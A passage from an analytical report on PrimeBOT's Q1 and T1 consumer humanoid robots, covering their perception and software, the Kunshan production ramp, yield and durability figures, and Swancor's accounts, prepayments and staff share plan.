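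Neither report describes the training method or gives any results, such as how often the Q1 falls in an hour of walking on carpet. The 152 versions might reflect thorough work or a problem that was hard to solve.

### Seeing with cameras alone

Many robots measure distance directly, with a laser scanner or a depth camera like the K1's. PrimeBOT has chosen what Peng calls a purely visual approach, in which software works out distances from ordinary images. The sensors cost less, but the algorithms have to do more.

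One way to estimate distance is to compare the images from two cameras side by side, as people do with two eyes. A near object shifts more between the two images than a far one. For example, if the cameras are six centimetres apart and an object one metre away shifts by 30 pixels, an object three metres away shifts by only ten. A one-pixel error in measuring the shift then makes the distance wrong by about three centimetres at one metre, but by about 30 at three. A neural network can also estimate depth from a single image, using cues such as the usual size of a chair. Peng didn't specify which method PrimeBOT uses.

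Cameras have trouble with blank walls, glass doors and dark corridors, all of which are common in homes. According to the DoNews article, a robot's camera also has to cope with a wider range of brightness than a phone's. A robot following a child can't move to find better light, as someone taking a photo can. But a camera image contains far more than distances. It can show that an object is a cat, which would be hard to tell from a laser scan.

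"Purely visual" can only describe how the robots perceive their surroundings, because they also need to measure their joint angles and body tilt to balance. The T1 has nine sensors, about three times the industry norm according to PrimeBOT, and together they cover all directions. 智东西 doesn't list the sensors by type. The standard T1 has this coverage too, but only the T1 Pro's more expensive software uses it for all-round obstacle avoidance.

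### Conversation

A user wakes the robot with a spoken phrase and can then talk with it over several turns, with the robot taking account of what came before. Usually, one program turns the user's speech into text, a language model composes a reply, and another program speaks it. Recognizing speech is harder on a robot because its motors make noise next to the microphones, and the user may be across the room with a television on. Quiet joints therefore help the robot hear, as well as making it more comfortable to be around.

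Other companies supply much of the content. The Q1 launched with a connection to WorkBuddy, an AI agent from the internet company Tencent, according to the headline of IT之家's *稚晖君发布启元 Q1 和 T1 人形机器人* (2026). WorkBuddy lets a user direct the robot in everyday language. The education company Youdao provides spoken English practice. On 4 December, 每日经济新闻's *人形机器人也要辅导作业了？* (2026) reported that both robots would gradually receive homework-help features from Volcano Engine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner ByteDance. A child will be able to show the robot a question and get an explanation, or have it mark finished work.

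The homework service has the same abilities as ByteDance's study product Doubao Aixue, which doesn't need a robot. This is sensible engineering, since a small robot company would be unlikely to build a better tutor than ByteDance. But it means a buyer can't judge PrimeBOT's robotics by how well the Q1 converses. The robot's physical presence may still make a child more willing to listen, though that would require little skill in using its body.

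### What developers can control

PrimeBOT plans to let people program the robots at several levels. Children would drag blocks on a screen. Adults with no programming experience would describe what they want in ordinary language, and an AI agent would write the program, check it for errors and put the steps in order. Professional developers could control the movement and torque of single joints, or use more than 100 ready-made "atomic capabilities", which are basic functions for building larger skills.

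When a user programs the robot with blocks, PrimeBOT's controller keeps it standing, but a user who sends torques to the knee must handle balance and keep the joint soft. This access makes the Q1 Explorer a research platform, since a student can replace the walking controller with one trained at home. Leaving balance to the user may also be a reason, besides the 7,000 yuan, for PrimeBOT to keep that level of access out of the basic version.

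In one early example, a secondary school student in Beijing connected a Q1 to the student's own app and the family computer. The system photographs homework questions, solves them and prints explanations. Liu described it to the visitors in Kunshan almost a month before the news of the Volcano Engine service, which suggests that outside developers can find uses before the company does. PrimeBOT told 邓 that more than 1,000 developer partners had joined its platform and were adding over 100 skills a month. A skill could be anything from a new dance to a new way of climbing stairs, so the count is a poor measure of how capable the robots are becoming.

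### The November update

Two days before the 10,000th robot, PrimeBOT released its first major software update, with more than 50 changes across the Q1 and T1. The fullest list is in DoNews' *启元机器人完成首次OTA升级，Q1/T1功能全面拓展* (2026), a news item written by an AI model, according to its disclaimer.

Both robots received PrimeTOOLKIT, which lets developers write a program and install it on the robot in one step, and PrimeFLOW, which designs new shells or skins from a description or picture. They also got the English practice and introductory AI courses. The Q1 gained six characters to switch between, task reminders and the ability to wake when somebody touches its head. The T1 gained the ability to make remote audio and video calls, take photos on a spoken command and turn photos into cartoons.

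Some of these functions had already appeared at the September launch, when 智东西 described PrimeFLOW, video calls and English practice. Buyers who received a robot in early October may therefore have waited a month for functions they had read about. Such delays are common with new electronics, but they are a reason to treat the launch demonstrations as showing planned features.

The most interesting item on DoNews' list is the T1's new ability to recognise stairs and switch by itself between wheels and four legs to go up or down them. The robot has to see the stairs, judge that wheels won't work, change shape and place its feet, so all three layers have to work together. This kind of physical ability distinguishes a robot from a talking tablet. It doesn't follow that the T1 can do this reliably, and a mistake on stairs could be expensive.

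### How much of this is learned physical skill

Both robots count as embodied AI in the broad sense. In a stricter sense, the term means physical skills that a machine has learned and can adapt to new situations. Walking and balance probably meet this standard, if PrimeBOT trains its controllers as most of the field does. Following a person through a house and handling stairs plausibly do too. Homework help and English practice don't, and neither does getting to the right room when a parent steers the T1 from the office.

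The use of hands is almost entirely missing. 向 lists fine manipulation among the upright T1's uses, but this is hard to reconcile with Humanoid.Guide, which lists the robot as having no fingers. The Q1 has five-fingered hands, but they can't do delicate work. Learning matters most for handling objects because every shirt, for example, lies differently on the floor.

PrimeBOT does work on this in its laboratory. Dong Hao, an associate professor at Peking University, joined as chief scientist in January 2026 and leads an institute that studies household tasks. According to 向, the institute's clothing model lets a robot recognise, gather and carry garments and put them in a washing machine without human help. The institute has also worked with Peking University and the retailer JD.com to build a dataset on operating household appliances. It has built a test, with more than 22,000 records of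 everyday behaviour, of whether a robot can work out where a particular person tends to leave things. PrimeMind, a planned model for long household tasks, already ran at the launch on a robot larger than the Q1 or T1.

None of this is evidence about the 10,000 robots, which are smaller and lack suitable hands. Dong told 邓 that the strategy is to make a few tasks 100% reliable before adding others, and that slow is better than chaotic. This is sensible for a robot near children, but it means the products the company sells don't include its most ambitious embodied AI.

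Q1 owners may still benefit from later software updates. PrimeBOT can use them to connect a better brain, as it is already doing with the homework service, or to install a better walking controller, but they can't add the hand that PrimeBOT is still developing.

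## Rolled off the line: output, capacity and yield

If the count is right, PrimeBOT built 10,000 robots within seven weeks of the launch, which is impressive. The company's published figures for capacity, pace and yield measure different things and don't entirely fit together.

| What it measures | PrimeBOT's figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative output: all robots finished since production began | 5,000, then 10,000 | 25 October, 8 November |
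| Daily capacity: how many robots the line can finish in a day | from 10 to 240 in 37 days | early November |
| Production pace: the time between one finished robot and the next | 2.5 minutes | 23 September, 25 October |
| First-pass yield: the share that pass testing the first time, without repairs | 97% for joints, 89% for whole robots | early November |

This list does not include daily output, the number of robots a factory finishes on a given day, and capacity is easily mistaken for it. At the ceremony for the 5,000th robot, Gao Quanzhong said that daily capacity had risen from ten-odd robots to more than 200, according to 中金在线's *启元机器人第5000台个人机器人正式下线* (2026). Yicai Global's English report gave this as "daily output exceeding 200 units".

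Capacity can far exceed output. Lens Technology, which assembles robots for PrimeBOT, opened a site at Yong'an in November 2025 with a stated capacity of 500,000 robots a year. By the end of December it had delivered a first batch of just over 600, according to 浏阳日报's *蓝思智能“牵手”上纬新材 落子万台级机器人产线* (2026). At full capacity, the site would produce that many in less than half a day.

Pace is also easy to misread. Nobody builds a Q1 in 2.5 minutes. Each robot takes much longer to pass through the factory, but many are in progress at once, and one reaches the end every 2.5 minutes. (UBTECH's line for industrial humanoids finishes one every ten minutes, as Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports.)

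Xinhua reported PrimeBOT's pace of 2.5 minutes per robot on 23 September, three days after the launch. By the company's own account, output had yet to rise from ten robots a day. Ten robots take only 25 minutes at that pace, so the line can't have kept it up all day. The figure was probably the line's design speed, or a speed it reached in short bursts. Gao said a month later that the company had achieved this pace. A line that keeps it up for ten hours makes exactly 240 robots, so the capacity figure may simply be the pace multiplied by a long working day.

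### From parts to a walking robot

The DoNews article gives the fullest description of the Kunshan factory. A Q1 has more than 300 parts by a coarse count, which presumably treats some ready-made assemblies as single parts. Driverless carts carry materials between workstations. PrimeBOT and its suppliers have set up a shared warehouse for raw materials, so a late delivery is less likely to stop the line.

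Workers first build the robot in sections, assembling the egg-sized joints at one station and the waist and hips at another. The hips, arms and legs then run for about half an hour in an "ageing" test. Machines with a loose screw or a badly seated connector tend to fail early, so the test exposes many of these faults while the section is still easy to open.

The test also takes up a lot of space. A robot leaves the line every 2.5 minutes, so a half-hour test needs room for 12 robots' worth of hips, arms and legs at once. The visitors on 8 November saw rows of limbs under test.

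Heads go into a soundproof box that looks like a refrigerator. Equipment inside checks how well the microphones pick up speech, how the speaker sounds, and how much background noise the head produces. All three would be hard to measure on an open factory floor. A robot with a poor microphone would seem stupid to its owner however good its language model was.

After final assembly, the robots walk on treadmills, dozens at a time according to DoNews. If there were 30, and one finished every 2.5 minutes, each would have walked for about 75 minutes. This is a guess based on a reporter's rough count, but it suggests that the robots get a proper trial before packing.

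The factory stores each robot's test results. Liu Dongfang said the data stay traceable for the robot's whole life, so if one breaks down in somebody's home, engineers can look up how it performed before it left the factory. If the records also link parts to individual robots, as Gao's description of "full-process traceability" implies, the company can find the robots affected by a supplier's bad batch without recalling all of them.

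All this testing is necessary because two robots with identical parts can still walk differently. In People's Daily's *带着上下游，人形机器人加速跑起来* (2026), a report from another humanoid factory, in Foshan, Li Deping, who heads the AI teaching and research office at Jinan University, explained that humanoids have a chain of many joints, so small differences, such as how tightly a screw is turned, grow into visible errors in walking and grasping. On a leg 40 centimetres long, about right for a Q1, a hip that is half a degree out puts the foot 3.5 millimetres from its calculated position, and errors in the knee and ankle can add to this.

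Engineers can correct part of this by calibrating each robot, which means measuring its errors and storing the corrections in its software. This helps with a joint that is consistently half a degree out, but not with one that works loose. Gao lists calibration among the steps at PrimeBOT.

The Foshan factory also has a cruder final test, in which workers shove each robot hard and it has to stay on its feet. PrimeBOT's published account mentions only "treadmills and other equipment" at this stage, so it is unclear whether the Q1 gets this test before shipping.

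### Lens, Huguang and PrimeBOT

Contractors' employees run what Xinhua calls "China's PrimeBOT production line". Lens, one of the contractors, is best known for smartphone glass and has made robots and robot parts for more than ten years. 浏阳日报 reported that it shipped over 3,000 complete humanoids in 2025. 东方财富网 reported that Lens's robot subsidiary signed an agreement with Swancor on 18 July 2026 to machine precision parts, make joint modules and assemble whole robots on a line planned for roughly 10,000 units. The Kunshan site began preparing in late August and finished its first robot in late September.

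PrimeBOT defines the product and develops its core technology and engineering design. Lens turns the design into steps that hundreds of workers can repeat. According to DoNews, this includes improving equipment, working out the assembly process, building automated lines and designing the final tests. The companies set standards and tests together. When they disagree, Liu said, they decide according to what consumers need, and the party closer to the consumer (presumably PrimeBOT) has more say.

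According to the article, this is more than ordinary contract manufacturing because Lens joins in from the development and trial stages. That is plausible, but the description suits both companies. Lens would like investors to see it as more than an assembler, and PrimeBOT benefits from the reputation of a large electronics manufacturer. The two companies could work together more closely. Lens told investors that its work for PrimeBOT would range from single parts to whole modules and draw on the group's bulk purchasing, as reported in 东方财富网's *蓝思科技：双方正从规模放量逐步向ODM及供应链垂直整合过渡* (2026).

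Lens had also worked with AgiBot since 2024, which gave PrimeBOT another head start.

A second contractor, Kunshan Huguang Auto Harness (沪光股份), gets much less attention. It makes wiring for cars, and one of its subsidiaries agreed, also on 18 July, to assemble PrimeBOT's robots and supply their wiring, according to 证券时报's *沪光股份携手启元机器人，加速消费级具身智能规模化落地* (2026). At the ceremony for the 5,000th robot, Zhou Ye, who manages Huguang's robot factory, said that humanoid prototypes are easy but stable mass production is hard, and that Huguang was applying its methods from making car parts to solve this.

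PrimeBOT calls its approach "automotive standard + 3C volume", where 3C is the Chinese industry's term for computers, communications and consumer electronics. The phrase matches its two contractors, one from the car industry and the other from the phone industry. 金融界's *上纬新材两款消费级具身智能机器人累计下线1万台* (2026), a summary generated by an AI model, explains "automotive standard" only as car-grade quality control combined with precision electronics manufacturing, and names no particular standard that the robots meet.

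Huguang told investors in a stock exchange notice on 27 October that it provides assembly and processing, while Swancor holds the patents, the technology and the right to sell the robots. Huguang's income from this work was about 2.2 million yuan from January to October, a tiny share of its revenue, according to 第一财经's *沪光股份：1—10月机器人专用线束业务实现营业收入约961万元* (2026).

### Five thousand robots in fourteen days

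PrimeBOT counted 5,000 new robots between 25 October and 8 November, an average of 357 a day. A capacity of 240 a day gives only 3,360 in 14 days, which leaves 1,640 robots unexplained. Even at 300 a day, the factory's next target, the total would have been 4,200.

The problem extends beyond that fortnight. DoNews reports that formal mass production at the contract plant began in October. If the 37 days of rising capacity ended on 8 November, they began on 2 October, which is consistent with that report. A steady climb from 10 to 240 robots a day over that period would produce about 4,600. At 240 a day throughout, the factory would have made 8,880. Some robots must date from September, since the first buyers received theirs on 1 October, but a few weeks at ten a day would add only a few hundred.

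The most likely explanation is that the 240 figure covers only part of the production. DoNews gives it as the capacity of the Kunshan campus, only one of PrimeBOT's production sites, but Xinhua gives it as the capacity of the company's line and doesn't mention other sites.

Gao's figure of more than 200 a day might then be for Huguang's factory, since the factory's manager was at the ceremony, and the 240 might be for Lens's. If so, the two factories could together make at least 440 robots a day, or 6,160 in a fortnight, and making 5,000 would take about four-fifths of that capacity. But Huguang is a Kunshan company too, and the "Kunshan campus" may include its production. In that case, both figures are for the same production, which rose from more than 200 a day to 240, and the gap remains.

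Huguang's income of 2.2 million yuan gives a rough idea of how many robots it may have assembled. That would cover 4,400 robots at a fee of 500 yuan each, or 1,100 at 2,000 yuan each. Nobody has published the fee, and Huguang may book the income some time after doing the work, so this only suggests that its share of assembly could be large enough to matter.

Longer hours could also account for the gap. Factories usually state capacity for a normal working day, but a line that finishes a robot every 2.5 minutes would make 357 in just under 15 hours, which two shifts would cover. A young company nearing a milestone during the autumn shopping season might well ask its contractors for a second shift.

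Another possibility is that PrimeBOT had a stock of nearly finished robots on 25 October. If the counter includes only robots that have passed every test, those waiting for a repair or a missing part would be counted later. This would explain the whole gap only if about 1,640 more robots were waiting at the start of the fortnight than at the end.

The ceremonies may also have been held some time after the robots left the line. Both took place on a Sunday, and at the one on 25 October Gao handed the 5,000th robot, a T1 marked "NO.5000", to a user, Dong Xuan. It had presumably already been tested. At 240 a day, 5,000 robots take 21 days, so the 5,000th would have had to leave the line around 18 October. That date would make the second 5,000 believable but the first 5,000 harder to explain, because it removes a week from the period when capacity was lowest.

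None of these explanations implies wrongdoing, and several could be true at once. PrimeBOT could settle the matter by publishing output by factory and by day, or even the split between the Q1 and the T1, but it has released no such breakdown. For now, the figures of 240 a day and 10,000 robots both come from the company, and they are consistent only if there was some further production.

### Twenty thousand a month

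The near-term goal at Kunshan is 300 robots a day, or 9,000 in a 30-day month. But DoNews also reports a plan for capacity of more than 10,000 a month for each of the Q and T product lines, starting in December. That is at least 20,000 a month, or about 667 a day with no days off, more than twice the Kunshan goal.

The article gives 300 a day as a target for the campus. If it meant 300 for each product line, the two together would make 18,000 a month and the targets would nearly agree. A production line that finishes a robot every 2.5 minutes around the clock makes 576 a day, so PrimeBOT will need a second line or a faster one to reach 667.

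Joints may limit output more tightly than assembly does. PrimeBOT reports that its daily capacity for joint modules rose from 400 to 4,000 in ten days, which is enough for about 17 in each of 240 robots. A Q1 has 22 motorised joints, while a T1 has 16 by an unverified count. If every joint uses the same kind of module, 4,000 are enough for 250 T1s but only 182 Q1s. The joint and assembly figures agree if the factory makes mostly T1s. They could also agree if some joints, such as those in the neck, use smaller motors from another supplier.

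Full production of 4,000 joints a day would supply only 11 joints per robot at 357 robots a day, too few for either model. Building 10,000 robots takes 160,000 to 220,000 joints, or 40 to 55 days of full joint production. PrimeBOT must therefore have started stockpiling joints before the launch or had another source.

Lens has developed an automated line that can make 400,000 joints a year and plans to move it to Kunshan. Making 20,000 robots a month, half of them Q1s, would take about 380,000 joints a month, and the new line would supply less than a tenth of them. If 20,000 a month is a serious plan, PrimeBOT has to roughly triple its joint production as well as its assembly. This could be possible, since it has already managed a tenfold increase in ten days, but going from 400 to 4,000 may have required only more people and machines at stations that already worked.

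### What 89% means

PrimeBOT says 89% of whole robots now pass their tests on the first attempt. If that rate had held for the entire run, about 1,100 of the 10,000 would have failed the first time and gone back for repair. The true number is probably higher, because yields tend to be lowest early in production.

These 1,100 robots can be repaired. A worker may only need to tighten a connector or replace an arm, after which the robot goes through the tests again and joins the count. But repairs take time and skilled people. At 240 robots a day, 26 fail daily. If each repair took two days, about 50 robots would be under repair or waiting for it at any time. Established electronics factories usually aim for first-pass yields in the high nineties, so 89% is decent for a product two months old but would be poor for a mature one.

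The yield for joints rose from 81% to 97%, which sounds almost perfect. To see why it isn't, suppose the factory put 17 untested joints into each robot. If faults occur independently, the chance that all of them work is the joint yield multiplied by itself 17 times:

0.97¹⁷ ≈ 0.60

Four robots in ten would contain at least one bad joint. The calculation is very sensitive to the yield of each part.

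| Share of joints that are good | Robots in which all 17 joints are good |
|---|---|
| 81% | 3% |
| 97% | 60% |
| 99.3% | 89% |

At the original yield of 81% per part, hardly any robot would have worked, so the factory tests joints and limbs before assembly. A worker can set aside a faulty joint at that stage, but removing one from a finished hip takes an hour.

The last row of the table also indicates how well this screening works. Since 89% of finished robots pass, at least 99.3% of the joints that reach final assembly must be good, even if every other part is flawless. The earlier tests must therefore catch most of the 3% of joints that are bad. If faults can occur in any of 300 parts, rather than only in the 17 joints, the same pass rate allows about one fault in every 2,600 parts.

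The yield depends on how strict the tests are. A factory can raise it immediately by accepting noisier joints or a shorter test walk, and PrimeBOT hasn't published its pass marks. The yield also doesn't show how many robots break down after they pass. Swancor called the yield good in its 8 November filing but gave no percentages.

### A million bends

Tests on the production line catch assembly faults but can't show whether a well-made robot will last. Durability testing wears robots out, so manufacturers do it only on samples. PrimeBOT's requirements include about a million bends for the wiring, about 100,000 cycles for the joints and an impact test for modules.

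The wiring gets the toughest treatment because it runs inside the joints, where it can't catch on furniture but bends every time the robot moves. A million bends take about eleven and a half days at one bend a second.

A walking robot that bends its knee once a second completes 100,000 joint cycles in 28 hours. An owner who walked a Q1 for an hour a day would reach that number in a month, and one who walked it for ten minutes a day would take about half a year. The knee wouldn't necessarily fail then, because a test cycle may involve a much heavier load than a step, and the company's phrase "100,000-level" could mean several hundred thousand. Lens describes the joints it developed with AgiBot as moving towards an industrial standard of 10,000 cycles, which only makes sense if the companies count different things.

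Gao presented these tests as requirements but did not say how many samples passed or what wore out first. The earliest buyers have had their robots since the beginning of October, so wear in the knees of those robots will soon provide better evidence.

### The Model 3 comparison

DoNews shows how unusual PrimeBOT's speed was by comparing it with Tesla's production of the Model 3. PrimeBOT made 10,000 robots in 49 days. Tesla began making and delivering the Model 3 in 2017 and first made 5,000 in a week at the end of June 2018, after almost a year of trouble.

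Tesla's 5,000 a week can't be compared directly with PrimeBOT's 10,000, which is a total rather than a weekly rate. PrimeBOT's best published fortnight averaged 2,500 robots a week, half of Tesla's rate. The Kunshan capacity of 240 a day is equivalent to 1,680 a week.

The products also differ greatly in size. A Model 3 weighs about 1.7 tonnes, and all 10,000 robots together weigh roughly as much as 90 of these cars. Tesla had to press, weld and paint steel bodies and build battery packs in enormous numbers. A Q1 fits on a workbench, and one person can carry it to the next station, so a factory can add capacity by adding tables and people. The article argues, correctly, that robots are harder to make in other respects, since they have many precise moving parts and the industry has no mature standards for building them.

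Tesla also ran its own factory and tried to automate much of it at once. Elon Musk later admitted that the automation had gone too far. PrimeBOT hired companies that already had buildings, workers and experience with robots, and Gao describes the assembly line as semi-automated. This was probably the wiser choice, and it explains much of the speed. A new phone or game console would be a fairer comparison, since contract manufacturers routinely take these from trial production to very large numbers within weeks.

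The 49 days also leave out months of preparation. Swancor had signed its contracts with Lens and Huguang 113 days before the 10,000th robot.

Tesla's slow ramp mattered so much because several hundred thousand people had paid deposits and were waiting for their cars, so almost every extra Model 3 had a buyer. PrimeBOT hasn't shown that it has such a queue. Without one, a factory that doubles its output in two weeks may just be building up unsold stock faster.

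## Delivered, sold and paid for: what the accounts show

Swancor's accounts contain some evidence that PrimeBOT has a queue of buyers. 上纬新材's *2026年半年度报告* (2026) reports that customers had paid 210 million yuan for robots by 30 June, almost two months before pre-orders opened. That would buy about 10,500 robots at the starting price. Yet *上纬新材前三季度亏损4.22亿元，机器人业务尚未确认收入* (吕, 2026) reports no robot revenue for the nine months to 30 September, the latest period with published accounts. The 210 million yuan probably didn't come from households, and the lack of revenue is mostly due to timing.

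### From the end of the line to a sale

The company records a finished robot as inventory, valued at what it cost to make, and the robot adds nothing to profit while it is in stock. It may then go to a dealer and on to a household, which may return it. Under the accounting rules, the company records a sale when the customer takes control of the robot, regardless of when the customer pays. If the customer pays earlier, the company records the money as a contract liability because it still owes the customer a robot.

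The moment when control passes depends on the type of sale.

| Where the robot is | How it normally appears in PrimeBOT's accounts |
|---|---|
| In PrimeBOT's warehouse | inventory |
| In a shop that pays only once it has sold the robot | still PrimeBOT's inventory |
| In a shop that has bought it outright | revenue |
| With a household that ordered online | revenue, less an allowance for expected returns |

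Online shoppers in China can generally return goods within seven days without giving a reason. A company that can predict how many goods will be returned records the rest as sales on delivery. If the product is too new for a prediction, the company has to wait until the return period ends to record the sales.

Suppose a dealer pays 17,000 yuan in June for a robot that arrives in October. The price includes 13% value-added tax, so 1,956 yuan is tax, and PrimeBOT records the other 15,044 as a contract liability. In September PrimeBOT builds the robot for 13,000 yuan (an invented figure) and records that amount as inventory. When the dealer takes delivery of the robot, PrimeBOT removes both entries and records revenue of 15,044 yuan and a gross profit of 2,044, even if the dealer has not yet sold it.

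Swancor could well be correctly reporting PrimeBOT robots as sold before any household has seen them. In its half-year report, it states that it sells both directly and through dealers, who buy the goods outright. That statement covers the whole company, including resins, and dates from before the robots went on sale, so the robot shops may have different terms.

### Deposits and franchised shops

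Private buyers can order a robot on WeChat, the shopping site Tmall or the video app Douyin, and can reserve one with a 1,000 yuan deposit, 易 reports. The deposit is only 5% of the price, so it is better evidence of interest than of a sale.

They can also visit an authorised shop in Shanghai, Guangzhou, Shenzhen, Hangzhou, Xiamen, Wuhan or Xi'an. At the launch, all of these were franchises, and PrimeBOT had no shops of its own. Franchising lets a young company open in seven cities quickly, using the franchisees' money. But because the robots pass through another business, one that has left the warehouse may not yet have reached a customer's home.

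The half-year report, published in mid-August, lists experience shops that the company had already "laid out" in the same seven cities. "Laid out" evidently includes shops that were only planned, since the Shenzhen shop was still behind its hoarding on 20 September and due to open at the end of the month.

A reporter who visited PrimeBOT's shops and launch event found that families made up more than half of the people asking about the robots, and technology enthusiasts some of the rest, 金融界 reported on 11 November. This fits the idea of a personal robot fairly well, but far more people ask about a robot in a shopping centre than buy one.

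PrimeBOT has kept adding sales companies. In September it formed a joint venture with the furniture company Shangpin Home Collection (尚品宅配) to open "robot-friendly home" showrooms. In November Swancor set up another in Hangzhou with the manufacturer Jingu and a local state investor, to build robots and run personal-robot services. On 3 December 东方财富网 reported that a new, wholly owned company, 启元新创（上海）商业有限公司, had registered robot sales as one of its activities. This may be preparation for opening company-owned shops, but Chinese companies usually register a wide range of activities, and this one also lists electronic components and displays.

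Neither PrimeBOT nor Swancor appears to have published the number of robots ordered or delivered. PrimeBOT must have a good idea of how many are in use, because on the day of the 10,000th robot it published the percentage active each month, which it could calculate only if it knew how many owners had switched one on. The magazine 证券市场周刊 phoned and emailed Swancor to ask when it would book robot revenue, but had received no answer when 中金在线 carried its article on 28 November.

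### The accounts to 30 September

PrimeBOT handed over its first robots on 1 October, one day after the third quarter ended. Swancor is therefore unlikely to have reported robot revenue for that quarter, unless dealers had taken control of some robots in September. The accounts show what the company spent and owed as it prepared to sell the robots.

| Million yuan | 31 December 2025 | 30 June 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
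|---|---|---|---|
| Contract liabilities | 4.3 | 188 | 200 |
| Inventory | 186 | about 185 | 452 |
| Owed to suppliers | 328 | 273 | 576 |
| Cash | 304 | 661 | 837 |
| Debts as a share of assets | 42% | 48% | 68% |

Some of these figures are derived from others. For example, 吕 gives the September inventory and its 142.9% increase since January, which together imply the December figure. The half-year report shows that inventory barely changed up to June, so nearly all of the increase of about 266 million yuan came in July, August and September.

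Swancor doesn't say how much of the inventory belongs to the robot business. Resin sales fell by 18% in the third quarter, which may have left some resin unsold, but that would hardly explain why the total more than doubled. The increase more likely came from robots and their parts, mostly parts, since the factories had finished few robots by then. If the parts for one robot cost 13,000 yuan, as in the example above, 266 million yuan would pay for about 20,000 sets. Such a stockpile would help explain how PrimeBOT could build 10,000 robots by 8 November.

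The half-year report warns that many core robot parts are custom-made and take a long time to order. If the design changes or demand disappoints, the company may be left with parts it can't use and have to write off some of their value.

Swancor hadn't yet paid for much of this. The amount it owed suppliers rose by about 303 million yuan in the third quarter, slightly more than the increase in inventory. Electronics companies often buy on credit, which works well if the products sell before payment is due, but Swancor will owe the money even if the robots haven't sold.

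The materials business earned a net profit of 63.5 million yuan in the nine months, while Swancor as a whole lost 422 million. The loss from the robots was therefore roughly 486 million. Swancor spent 360 million on robot research and development, more than half of it in the third quarter. Selling expenses for the whole company were 109 million yuan, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, including about 78 million in the quarter of the launch.

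Companies normally lose money while developing a first product because they spend before they sell. The more immediate concern is how Swancor funds this spending. In the first half, its operations brought in 208 million yuan in cash, nearly the same as the 210 million that robot customers had paid in advance. In the third quarter, its operations used about 180 million.

A loan of 450 million yuan more than filled the gap. It carries a fixed interest rate of 1.7% a year, and Swancor pays nothing until the loan falls due. Swancor must spend the money on developing, producing and marketing robots. The lender is 上纬国际控股, the holding company through which the previous owners controlled Swancor, rather than AgiBot. Companies in the lender's group have given up their votes but still own 20% of Swancor's shares, so the lender stands to gain if the robots succeed.

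The loan also helps explain why cash rose despite heavy losses and why debts reached 67.64% of assets, a figure reported in *上纬新材前三季度净亏4.22亿元* (胡, 2026). In November a robot subsidiary received a government grant of 40 million yuan, enough for only about a month of robot research at the average spending over the nine months.

### Who paid 210 million yuan?

The half-year report lists robot prepayments of 185,840,707.96 yuan, excluding VAT, under contract liabilities. Adding 13% VAT brings the total to 210 million, to the nearest yuan.

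A few large contracts would explain such a round total much better than thousands of household purchases at 19,999 yuan each, which would be very unlikely to add up to one. The most likely customers are the dealers who were to open the shops. Households also had no obvious way to pay, since pre-orders hadn't opened. The total divides into exactly 30 million yuan for each of the seven cities, though this may well be a coincidence.

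The note on contract liabilities doesn't name the customers, so the money could also have come from one large distributor, or from an education company that wanted robots for its classrooms. 吕 doesn't identify them either, but points out that the payments came before public sales began, while PrimeBOT was setting up its shops.

If those who paid in advance were dealers, their payments are meaningful evidence of demand. They are stronger evidence than a letter of intent or a queue at a trade fair, because a dealer who pays in advance risks money on finding customers. Swancor also expected to recognise all its contract liabilities as revenue in 2026, so it presumably planned to deliver these robots by 31 December.

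But dealers can be wrong about a new product. They had to decide whether to order before the public could buy one, and perhaps before they knew the final price. A franchisee may also have to order a minimum number of robots to get the right to open a shop, in which case the franchisee is paying partly for the territory.

The number of robots the payments cover is also uncertain. If dealers paid the full price of 17,000 yuan per robot, 210 million yuan covers about 12,400 robots. If they paid only a 30% down payment, the orders come to about 41,000. The contracts might also let dealers return unsold robots, which would make the orders much less firm.

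Far less came in around the public launch. Pre-orders opened in August and sales began on 20 September, but contract liabilities rose only from 188 million yuan at the end of June to 200 million at the end of September. The increase of about 12 million would correspond to roughly 13,000 deposits of 1,000 yuan, or 650 robots paid for in full.

This is weak evidence of low demand. Shopping sites in China usually hold a customer's money until the goods arrive, so Swancor's accounts may leave out many online orders. People may also have waited to see a robot in a shop before buying one. Still, nearly all the robot payments visible in Swancor's accounts up to 30 September arrived before July.

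### What 10,000 robots would bring in

At the starting price of 19,999 yuan, 10,000 robots come to 200 million yuan. Without VAT, Swancor's revenue would be about 177 million:

10,000 × 19,999 ÷ 1.13 ≈ 177 million yuan

Dealers need a share of this, and if they keep 15% of the price, Swancor receives about 150 million. But some buyers will choose a Q1 Explorer or a T1 Pro. If a third of buyers do, average revenue rises by about 14%, which nearly makes up for the dealers' cut.

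The prepayments, at 186 million yuan without VAT, are slightly more than the full retail value of the first 10,000 robots. Most of the robots may therefore already belong, in effect, to customers who paid in the first half. That would be a good answer to the worry about unsold stock, at least for Swancor. The robots would also bring in revenue but little new cash, since the money arrived months ago and has helped pay for their development.

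So far Swancor has said very little about robot sales. In its filing of 8 November, the company described robot revenue as a low share of its total, 黄 reports. That could be true whether PrimeBOT had sold a few hundred robots or every one it had built. By that date Swancor had probably sold about 1.4 billion yuan of materials in 2026. Another 177 million yuan from 10,000 robots would be about 11% of the total, which a cautious company could easily call low.

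At the invented cost of 13,000 yuan and dealer price of 17,000, the first 10,000 robots would earn a gross profit of about 20 million yuan, while the business lost 486 million in nine months. A researcher whom 金融界 quotes under the pseudonym Wang Nan thinks that unit costs may be high while production is still growing and that a price of 19,999 yuan leaves little room for profit.

PrimeBOT's competitors face the same problem. 易 reports that the founder of Noetix recently said the gross margin on Bumi was modest and that consumer sales were still an investment once research costs were included. Noetix hopes to profit from its robots in 2027.

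The accounts for the fourth quarter will be the first to include deliveries. Swancor has until the end of April 2027 to publish its annual report, but if it expects a loss for the year, the rules for its section of the Shanghai exchange require it to say so by the end of January. The report should show revenue and, ideally, how much of the inventory is finished robots. If revenue were 150 million yuan, for example, the inventory figure would help show whether few robots were left in stock or another 10,000 were in a warehouse.

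### The staff share plan

Swancor has set a target for robot sales through a bonus scheme. A draft plan published in August would let 347 employees buy about 8.07 million shares, 2% of the company, at 91.85 yuan each. They get the shares only if the "new business", meaning everything except materials, meets conditions listed by 中金在线.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New-business revenue | at least 25% of company total | at least 160% above 2026 | at least 700% above 2026 |
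| New invention patent applications | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Research spending | at least 40% of new-business revenue | up at least 100% | up at least 300% |

Missing any one condition means that no shares vest for that year. There is no partial credit for selling almost enough robots.

To see what the revenue condition requires in 2026, suppose materials sales reach 1.6 billion yuan, after 1.21 billion in the first nine months. If robot revenue is R, the target is:

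R ÷ (1.6 billion + R) = 0.25

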